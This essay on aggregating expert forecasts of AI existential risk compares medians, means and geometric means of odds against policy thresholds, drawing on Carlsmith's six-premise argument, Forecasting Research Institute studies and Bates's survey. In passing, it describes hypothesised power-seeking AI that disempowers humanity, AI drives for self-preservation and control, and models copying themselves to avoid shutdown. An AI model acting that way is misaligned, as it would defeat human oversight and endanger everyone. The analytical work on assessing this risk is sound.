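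The panel of five, with estimates of 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 20% and 60%, votes three to two for acting at a threshold of 4% and three to two against at 10%. A panel with an even number of members can tie. The government's two experts, at 10% and 0.1%, split one to one over the 2% threshold, and the median is above the threshold only because the median of two estimates is their arithmetic mean, here 5.05%.

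### What an expert can gain by exaggerating

Suppose the expert at 20% wants the panel's published figure to be as close to 20% as possible. If everyone answers honestly, the arithmetic mean is 17.1%. By answering 34.45% instead, this expert can make it exactly 20%. The median is 5%, and a higher answer from this expert doesn't change it. Only an answer below 5% would, and that would move the median further from 20%.

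Organisers often encourage honesty by paying people for accuracy. But as Laraki and Varloot (2021) point out in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, payment can't work if the event is far in the future or if a bad decision could be catastrophic. Both conditions apply to extinction by 2100.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules give nobody a reason to misreport. He assumed that each panel member has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they lie from it in either direction. Under this assumption, any such rule that is also efficient and treats members alike takes the median of the members' answers and some fixed ballots, which the organiser chooses in advance. A panel of n needs at most n − 1 fixed ballots.

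For the panel of five, that means up to four fixed ballots. Two at 0% and two at 100% cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Four at 100% give the highest of the five estimates, and four at 0% give the lowest. Rules that take the highest or lowest estimate therefore also resist this kind of exaggeration.

When its result is compared with a threshold, each of Moulin's rules works as a vote, and the rules differ only in how many experts' votes are needed to act. The median of nine ballots exceeds 2% if at least five of them do. If two of the fixed ballots are above 2%, at least three experts' ballots must be too, but one expert is enough if four fixed ballots are above 2%.

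Laraki and Varloot study a version with evenly spaced fixed ballots, which for five experts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If some members answer 100% and the rest 0%, this rule gives the same result as the arithmetic mean, so it seems to let the size of a minority affect the result without rewarding exaggeration. For the panel of five, it gives 20%. But all four fixed ballots lie above a 2% threshold, so one worried expert is enough to meet it.

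Moulin's assumption fails for an expert who cares more about the decision than about the published number. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1% and thinks 0.5% would justify the measure, but the government's threshold is 2%. That expert has a reason to report 3%. The median can't prevent this, but it counts the report as only one answer above the threshold, however high it is. With the arithmetic mean, the same expert could answer 100% and put a panel of 49 over the threshold even if the other 48 answered 0%.

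### Distance from the threshold

The median's main drawback is that it ignores how far the minority's estimates are above the threshold. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 1%, 1%, 90% and 90%. The median is 1%, so a government with a 2% threshold doesn't act, and it would make the same decision if the last two had answered 2.1%. If it considers all five equally likely to be right, its own probability of catastrophe should be 36.6%. The measure from the earlier example, which costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 50 times the probability, would then prevent an expected loss of 18.3.

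The median can also favour action when the arithmetic mean doesn't. Answers of 0%, 0%, 2.1%, 2.1% and 2.1% have a median of 2.1% and a mean of 1.26%. The measure prevents an expected loss of only 0.63, so a government that acts on the median spends 0.37 more than it saves.

These two kinds of mistake differ greatly in size. If the median of five estimates is above 2%, at least three of them are, so the mean is at least 1.2% and acting wastes at most 0.4. If the median is exactly 2%, three members could estimate 2% while the other two are certain of catastrophe. The mean would then be 41.2%, and the government would forgo a net gain of 19.6 by not acting. Anyone who accepts the total-probability argument for the arithmetic mean should therefore worry much more about a median just below a low threshold than about one just above it.

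The median makes more sense if very high answers are probably errors, for example because some respondents misread the question. There is less reason to suspect such errors when the members of a panel have argued with each other for weeks.

### Yearly risk and risk over a lifetime

Two experts put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.001% and 1%, and the government will act if the risk over 75 years reaches 30%. If the government first converts each yearly risk p into a 75-year risk, 1 − (1 − p)^75, it gets 0.075% and 52.9%. Their arithmetic mean is 26.5%, so it doesn't act. If it averages the yearly risks first, it gets 0.5005% a year, which compounds to 31.4% over 75 years, so it acts.

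If each expert means a constant yearly risk and the government considers the experts equally credible, the first calculation is right, because whichever expert is correct will be correct in all 75 years. It was also right for the earlier estimates covering a century.

The geometric mean of odds has the same problem. Converting the yearly figures before pooling them gives 2.8%, and pooling them first gives 2.4%, so a threshold of 2.5% would be met only if the conversion came first.

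With an odd number of experts, the median avoids this problem. If a third expert says 0.1% a year, the median yearly risk is 0.1%, which compounds to 7.2% over 75 years, and the median of the three 75-year risks is also 7.2%. Converting the estimates changes the numbers but not their order, so the same expert stays in the middle. The same is true of converting to logarithms or odds. The threshold for action, 30% over 75 years, is about 0.47% a year, and two of the three estimates fall below it on either scale. With an even number of experts, the problem returns whenever the middle two disagree, because someone has to choose a scale on which to find the halfway point.

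The advantage also depends on using the same formula to convert everybody's estimates. If one expert expects the danger soon and another expects it late, a longer period can change whose estimate is the median.

### Two camps with few people between them

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study of why people disagree so much about AI. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. All the sceptics had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study,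 recommended some of the concerned participants.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics read the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

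| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement wasn't all due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. One of the most promising questions for resolving the disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

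According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

A panel like this is the worst case for the median. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 11 sceptics had answered 0.12%, all 11 concerned participants had answered 20%, and the organisers had then invited one more person.

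| Person added | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| A sceptic at 0.12% | 0.12% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| A concerned person at 20% | 20% | 10.5% | 1.9% |

With a 2% threshold, the arithmetic mean always leads to action and the geometric mean of odds never does. No panellist can move the median by exaggerating, but the organisers can move it from one camp to the other, and so change the decision, by choosing whom to invite last.

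The 22 real answers were less tightly clustered. Their median was 2.2%, their arithmetic mean about 12% and their geometric mean of odds 1.2%. The median lay halfway between the most worried sceptic, at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%. If any one of the concerned participants had dropped out, the median would have been exactly 2%, which does not exceed the government's threshold.

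The panel's median started at 3.5%. It fell because those two people lowered their estimates, one from 3% to 2% and the other from 4% to 2.4%. Another participant's drop from 60% to 30%, the largest change in the study, had no effect on the median but accounted for about half of the fall in the arithmetic mean, which started at 14.4%.

The study also shows that the group with the higher estimate can change with the period considered. A participant suggested a survey on a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median chance of such an outcome before 2100 was 35%, against 7.6% for the sceptics. For the century after that, the sceptics gave 12% and the concerned group 3%. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

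### Are experts in general divided like this?

The organisers deliberately recruited two groups of equal size, so the even split doesn't measure wider opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, also describes two camps. Members of one camp see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other camp sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

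In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median of a mixed panel could therefore depend on how many people come from each group. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded.

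The beliefs in each camp tend to go together, but people can still hold positions in between. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The median becomes unstable only when almost nobody answers near the middle. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, enough people answered 5% that one more respondent would not change the median.

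### Voting on the probability or on the action

So far, the government has set the threshold and the panel has supplied only the probability. A committee whose members each have their own threshold can contradict itself.

| Member | Estimate | Own threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | Don't act |
| Second | 5% | 1% | Act |
| Third | 1% | 2% | Don't act |
| Median | 5% | 2% | Act |

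Two of the three members oppose the measure. But if the committee takes the median estimate and the median threshold separately, 5% exceeds 2% and it adopts the measure. This happens because the most worried member also tolerates the most risk. The committee can also reject a measure that most members support. With estimates of 1%, 2% and 10% and respective thresholds of 0.5%, 5% and 4%, two of the three members want to act, but the median estimate of 2% is below the median threshold of 4%.

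The right procedure depends on who sits on the committee. If the members are elected and will be held accountable for the decision, voting on the action seems better, since each member has weighed the risk against the downsides of acting. If they are scientific advisers, the government asked for their knowledge of AI, not their views on how much risk society should bear, so it should collect only their probabilities and apply its own threshold.

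Someone who gives a low estimate of catastrophe may well have a low threshold for action too. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Sceptics' low estimates therefore don't show that they oppose safety measures, and a majority of them could vote for a measure even if their median estimate was below the government's threshold for it.

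### When estimates differ by many orders of magnitude

The median has the greatest effect when some estimates are almost zero and a few are not. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* set off a dispute about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to historical annual war deaths as a share of the world's population. Each distribution implied a probability that war would kill everyone in a given year. The median probability among the 100 best fits was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16 trillion. The arithmetic mean was 0.132%, about 20 billion times higher.

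Stephen Clare, whose earlier estimate had been about 0.012% a year, accepted that his figure was probably too high but thought Grilo's was far too low. With a nuclear-armed state at war in Ukraine and more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, he found it hard to believe that a war would cause extinction only once in 15 trillion years. A prior that low would also take an enormous amount of evidence to overcome. Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that the distributions were rival models, and that if the data couldn't distinguish between them, something close to the arithmetic mean was correct.

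Grilo agreed in theory, since war deaths can't follow two different distributions at once. But he thought the mean gave outliers too much weight in practice. The 33 best-fitting distributions all gave annual risks below one in 10 trillion. The 34th gave 0.0219%, which by itself made the mean tens of millions of times higher. Grilo thought such a model should perhaps get almost no weight, and that using the median was a simple way to achieve this.

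Here, "almost no weight" must mean less than about one in 3 billion, because a larger weight would make the 34th model's contribution to the annual risk exceed Grilo's median. A weight of one in a thousand would contribute an annual risk of about one in 5 million. Few people could be sure enough that a statistical model is wrong to give it less than one in 3 billion, and the different estimates from 33 other models certainly wouldn't justify that confidence.

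Grilo's objections to particular models are more persuasive. Clare preferred a power law, partly because it has some support in theories of war. But under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. No war could kill 80 billion people, so the model must fail somewhere near the point that matters for extinction. This is a good reason to lower its weight in an arithmetic mean, though it hardly justifies one in 3 billion.

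The dispute also shows when zeros do distort a median. So many of the best-fitting distributions gave a probability of exactly zero that the median was zero unless Grilo included at least the top 84. The result depended on how far down the ranking he went, just as the mean depended on whether he included the 34th. If half of a panel answers zero, the median can't properly reflect the other half's concern, and if more than half do, the median is zero however high the other estimates are.

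Grilo used a similar method in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), this time with data on conflicts from 1400 to 2000. He had told Clare that the tiny figure for war was a starting point based on history, not his best guess after considering everything else. He also agreed that an annual probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ would make no sense for extinction from AI.

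## Does it matter whether estimates are combined step by step or only at the end?

So far, each expert has given a single probability for the whole catastrophe. Many estimates of AI risk instead break the catastrophe into steps. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. A government that consults several such forecasters can average their final probabilities, or it can average their probabilities for each step and multiply the averages. The choice can determine whether the threshold is met, even if the government uses the same kind of average either way.

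### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example is Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument for expecting a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would let them do.

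| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
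| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises is 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Bates looked for revised probabilities for the premises and found none, but small changes to them would be enough to produce the higher total. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, doubles the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, his totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

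Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the final estimate. He would add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent. He also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

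Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones hold, so his total already allows for links between the steps. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model of AI risk built from layers, and argues that the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first seems. For example, four safeguards that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail 6.25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always fail together. Averaging several experts' answers step by step loses a different link, between each expert's own answers.

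### Two experts and two steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Expert A gives each step an 80% chance, for an overall chance of 64%. Expert B gives each step 10%, for an overall chance of 1%.

| Rule | Pool the totals | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 32.5% | 20.25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.8% | 16% |

The arithmetic mean for each step is 45%, and multiplying the two steps gives 20.25%. A government with a 25% threshold would therefore act if it averaged the totals but not if it averaged the steps. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling the steps gives the higher total instead. Each step comes to 40%, which gives 16% overall, so a government with a 15% threshold would act only if it pooled the steps.

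For the arithmetic mean, the size of the gap follows from a standard formula:

mean of the totals = (mean for step one × mean for step two) + covariance

The covariance is positive when people who give high answers to one step also tend to give high answers to the other. Expert A is 35 percentage points above the mean on both steps and expert B is 35 points below it on both, so the covariance is 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.1225. Adding this to 0.2025 gives 0.325. If A had instead answered 80% and 10%, and B 10% and 80%, each expert's total would be 8%, but the step-by-step figure would still be 20.25%.

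Suppose the government thinks one of the two experts is right about everything but doesn't know which. The total-probability argument then supports 32.5%. The step-by-step calculation goes wrong because it ignores what the first step would reveal about the experts. A gave that step an 80% chance and B gave it 10%, so if it happened, the government should raise its weight on A from 50% to 89%. Its probability for the second step would then be 72% instead of 45%. Multiplying 72% by the 45% for the first step gives 32.5% again.

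Averaging by step makes sense if being right about one step says nothing about being right on the other. This might be the case if one step depended on engineering and the other on politics. Let q be the probability that the same expert is right about both. If the experts are equally credible on each step, the total is

P = q × 32.5% + (1 − q) × 8%

because combining one expert's answer with the other's always gives 8%. At q = 0.5 the total is 20.25%, and it reaches the 25% threshold when q is about 0.69. In the two camps that Field described, people's beliefs about AI tend to go together, which suggests that q is well above one half.

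Pooling by step also makes the result depend on how many steps an analyst divides the argument into. Suppose the analyst splits each step into two equally likely parts, so that A gives about 89% to each of four steps and B gives about 32%. Their totals are still 64% and 1%.

| Number of steps | Arithmetic mean of each step, multiplied | Geometric mean of odds of each step, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
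| 1 | 32.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 20.25% | 16% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 19.5% |

As the analyst adds steps, the arithmetic figure falls towards 8%. The geometric figure rises towards 24%, because splitting the question pushes the answers for each step closer to 100%, where the geometric mean of odds lies nearer the higher answer. With four steps, the geometric figure is higher than the arithmetic one, which reverses their usual order. An analyst could therefore move the result past a threshold by changing the number of steps in the questionnaire.

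### The survey behind "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates applied this kind of pooling to real answers in the essay that put the risk at 1.6%. Bates posted it under the name Froolow and entered it in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder offering prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The Future Fund estimated the risk at 15%, assuming that AI with general human-level abilities gets built. It had given 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction.

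Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's argument, except that they assumed the AI would be built, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and excluded cases in which someone deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. The averages below are geometric means of odds, calculated after Bates replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%.

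| Step, if the earlier ones happen | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use the AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
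| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Whole catastrophe, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates argued that 18.7% was misleading because it ignored how uncertain each step was. To include that uncertainty, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. Bates simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, the simulation picked an answer to each of the six steps at random from the survey and multiplied the six answers, which could come from six different people.

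With experts A and B, this method produces four equally common forecasts: 64%, 8%, 8% and 1%. Three of the four are low because one low answer is enough to make the product small. No later answer can raise the product, since even 100% leaves it unchanged. Bates gives the example of four answers of 60% followed by one of 10%, which multiply to about 1.3%.

About half of the 5,000 forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates used their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, as the headline figure. The contest entry advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and to prepare a separate strategy for each case. It also recommended studying the individual steps, especially whether people could contain an AI that had already gained substantial resources, since experts and other respondents differed most on that step.

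Bates didn't conclude that the risk was negligible. The essay compares 1.6% to the chance of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, a risk that would make most people think hard before agreeing to donate. It also says that most safety measures that were worthwhile before would remain so.

### The same survey, combined in different ways

In replies to readers, Bates published enough further results to separate the effect of the averaging rule from the effect of mixing people's answers.

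| Procedure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers at random, then average the products | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the products | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With the arithmetic mean, simulating the uncertainty has no effect. The first two rows both give 9.7% because, when the answers are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from using the geometric mean of odds, and from using it after multiplying instead of before. Averaging first moderates a very low answer with the other answers to the same step, whereas multiplying first lets it shrink a whole forecast, which then strongly influences the geometric mean.

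Keeping each person's answers together raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. The increase would lead a government to act if it used the geometric mean of odds with a 2% threshold, or the arithmetic mean with a 10% threshold.

The answers to the direct question are harder to explain. Their geometric mean of odds was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying the same people's estimates for each step. Carlsmith's warning would explain the gap if people avoid giving high probabilities at each step, which makes the products too low. Bates thinks the direct answers are too high, because people underestimate how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied together. A few respondents whose steps multiply to almost zero could also account for much of the gap, since the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to values near zero.

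### May one take a geometric mean over possible worlds?

The essay describes its 5,000 forecasts as worlds that humanity might live in, and several readers objected that forecasts described this way should be combined with the arithmetic mean. One pointed out that 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%. These worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

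Another reader illustrated the objection with a bet. You win $80 if two coins both land heads, and lose $20 otherwise. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think the two cases are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which implies an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11. If you took the bet many times, with a new biased coin each time, you would win a quarter of the time, which matches the arithmetic mean.

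The comparison with aliens doesn't support using the geometric mean either. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is still a 50% chance that we would find none. The average is misleading because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is whether any exist. With AI risk, the estimates being averaged are already probabilities of catastrophe.

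The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, although Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the comments on the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman said the essay's headline estimate should have been 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds here too, partly because of its forecasting record. He thought the essay's main fault was treating the steps as independent, and that Bates should have pooled each respondent's overall estimate.

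Sevilla's defence treats the figures as people's forecasts. This fits the 42 respondents' answers, but it fits the 5,000 simulated forecasts much less well, because most of them combine several people's answers and may match nobody's opinion. On this survey, his own procedure gives the 2.3% in the table.

Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for both averages and weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, but thought the debate missed the point. Any single figure hides the distribution, so a decision based on an average can suit none of the actual cases.

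### May answers to different steps be mixed?

One reader imagined a sceptic who gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist who gives 99% to each. Multiplying the steps gives the sceptic a total of one in a million and the pessimist about 94%, and the arithmetic mean of these totals is 47%. Choosing one of their two answers at random for each step, and then multiplying, gives an arithmetic mean of 2.6%. This second method is right only if each expert has a separate 50% chance of being right about each step. The reader thought it more likely that such different answers came from different views of the world, which would affect every step.

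Bates accepted that this was the strongest argument against the method, but found only modest correlations between respondents' answers to different steps. The very low answers, which affect the result most, were more concentrated among a few respondents. Five people gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. Three people therefore gave three or more low answers, compared with about 0.3 expected if the 19 low answers had been scattered at random among the 42 respondents.

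Bates calculated results from each person's own answers, and these suggested that mixing different people's answers had made the estimate too low, perhaps by about half. Bates didn't consider this a serious problem when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the uncertainty, but an error of that size can easily decide whether the estimate meets a threshold.

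The headline figure also depends on a few extreme answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and Bates agreed that this was an important limitation.

Other readers questioned the chain itself, in which every step must happen for a catastrophe to occur. A model in which any one of several failures is enough would probably produce much higher estimates from the same kind of survey. Bates agreed that the model's structure was uncertain, and tested a version that merged some of the steps. Very low forecasts became less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Merging steps doesn't answer the objection, because the shorter chain still requires every remaining step to happen.

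### What survives with the arithmetic mean

The estimates count against the claim that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk. The 9.7% estimate is well above the 3% that would have changed the Future Fund's direction, and the 17.3% from respondents' own chains is higher than the fund's original 15%.

The finding that about half of the simulated forecasts were below 3% doesn't depend on the choice of average. Its meaning is less clear, because the simulation treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world. Suppose one respondent thinks survival is pure luck, with even odds. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to make safe, in which case survival is almost certain, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that almost nothing could help. Both would give catastrophe a 50% chance, so the survey couldn't distinguish them, even though only the second believes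 that the world is already either safe or dangerous.

The right decision can depend on why experts disagree, even when their survey answers are the same. If three-quarters of experts are sure that safe AI will be much harder to build and the rest are sure that it won't be, they may disagree about a technical fact that no policy can change. Or they may disagree about whether careless companies will be able to build advanced AI, which a government could influence. Safety measures could be worth much more in the second case.

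The advice to find out which world we live in is the best supported. For the government with experts at 10% and 0.1%, acting now has an average gain of 1.525. If it could first learn which expert was right, it would act only if the worried one was, gaining 4 in that case and 2 on average. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.475, almost half the measure's cost of 1, to find out. If both experts had said 5.05%, the average gain from acting now would be the same, but the government would gain nothing by waiting because there would be no disagreement to resolve.

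## Should some forecasters count for more than others?

A government usually can't find out which expert is right about AI, but it may have reasons to trust some forecasters more than others. The weights it gives them can change the result as much as the choice of averaging rule does.

### Two groups at three sets of weights

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a median estimate of about 0.4%, and the AI safety leaders who answered in 2026 had a median of 25%. Suppose for simplicity that both groups answered the same question and that a government takes a weighted average of the two figures. The table shows the average for three sets of weights and which of five thresholds (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%) each average meets.

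| Weight on 0.4% | Weight on 25% | Arithmetic mean | Thresholds met | Geometric mean of odds | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.9% | 1%, 2% | 0.6% | None |
| 50% | 50% | 12.7% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | 3.5% | 1%, 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 22.5% | All five | 17.6% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% |

The arithmetic mean is about eight times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, while the two averages within a row differ by a factor of less than five. The arithmetic mean meets a 2% threshold for action unless the 25% group gets less than about 6.5% of the weight.

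Even when every person counts equally, the choice of panel members determines how much weight each group gets. A panel of nine superforecasters and one AI safety leader, for example, has the weights in the top row.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

In the 1980s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model, a method that weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. As Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the experts answer these along with the client's questions. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. In one study of food-borne illness, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the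 answer was 200).

For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The model then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit the true values. If seven of ten true values fell outside someone's 90% ranges, that person would score close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 attempts. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

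Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared these weights with equal weights in 49 studies involving 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in five million tries.

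They also tested whether some experts were better or just lucky. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members, a thousand times over, and scored the resulting imaginary experts. If real experts differed only by luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Skill on some questions therefore carried over to others in the same field.

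Earlier tests were less clear. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found an advantage for performance weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. They also report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not in a later set of 40. These researchers left out one question at a time, which Cooke says is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question.

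Even if Cooke is right, the advantage of performance weights may not apply to AI catastrophe. They did better because they gave narrower ranges, while their statistical accuracy on the test questions was slightly lower than that of equal weights. A p(doom) is a single probability, so there is no range to narrow. Performance weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, changing which calibration questions set the weights moved seven experts between having none of the weight and having all of it. This matters little if experts roughly agree, but for the imaginary panel whose estimates run from 0.05% to 60%, it could change whether almost any threshold is met.

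### How the tournament's forecasters have done since 2022

The 2022 tournament offers a test closer to the subject, because participants also answered questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. These covered topics including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on those 38.

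Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a far larger gain than picking the most accurate group would have given. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

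On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
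| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A government could use these results to weight the two groups' forecasts. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction and the AI experts' 3%, for an arithmetic mean of 1.7%. The experts gave the QuALITY result 2.2 times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, that result alone raises the experts' weight from 50% to 68%. The mean rises to 2.2%, which meets the 2% threshold. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give the experts over 98% of the weight. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so this would count much the same evidence four times.

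Different questions would have favoured the superforecasters. Their median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, while the experts' was 60 times too high. AI questions are more relevant to AI catastrophe, but someone who correctly predicts AI's mathematics scores may still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

The institute checked whether participants who did better on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. For a panel of n people whose weights add up to 1,

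weighted mean = equal-weight mean + n × (covariance of weights and estimates).

If accuracy is unrelated to the size of people's estimates, the covariance should be around zero, so weighting by accuracy shouldn't systematically raise or lower the result. It can still change the result by chance. A method that gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer would, in effect, pick one person's estimate at random. On the panel of five, the result would have a three in five chance of being above 2%.

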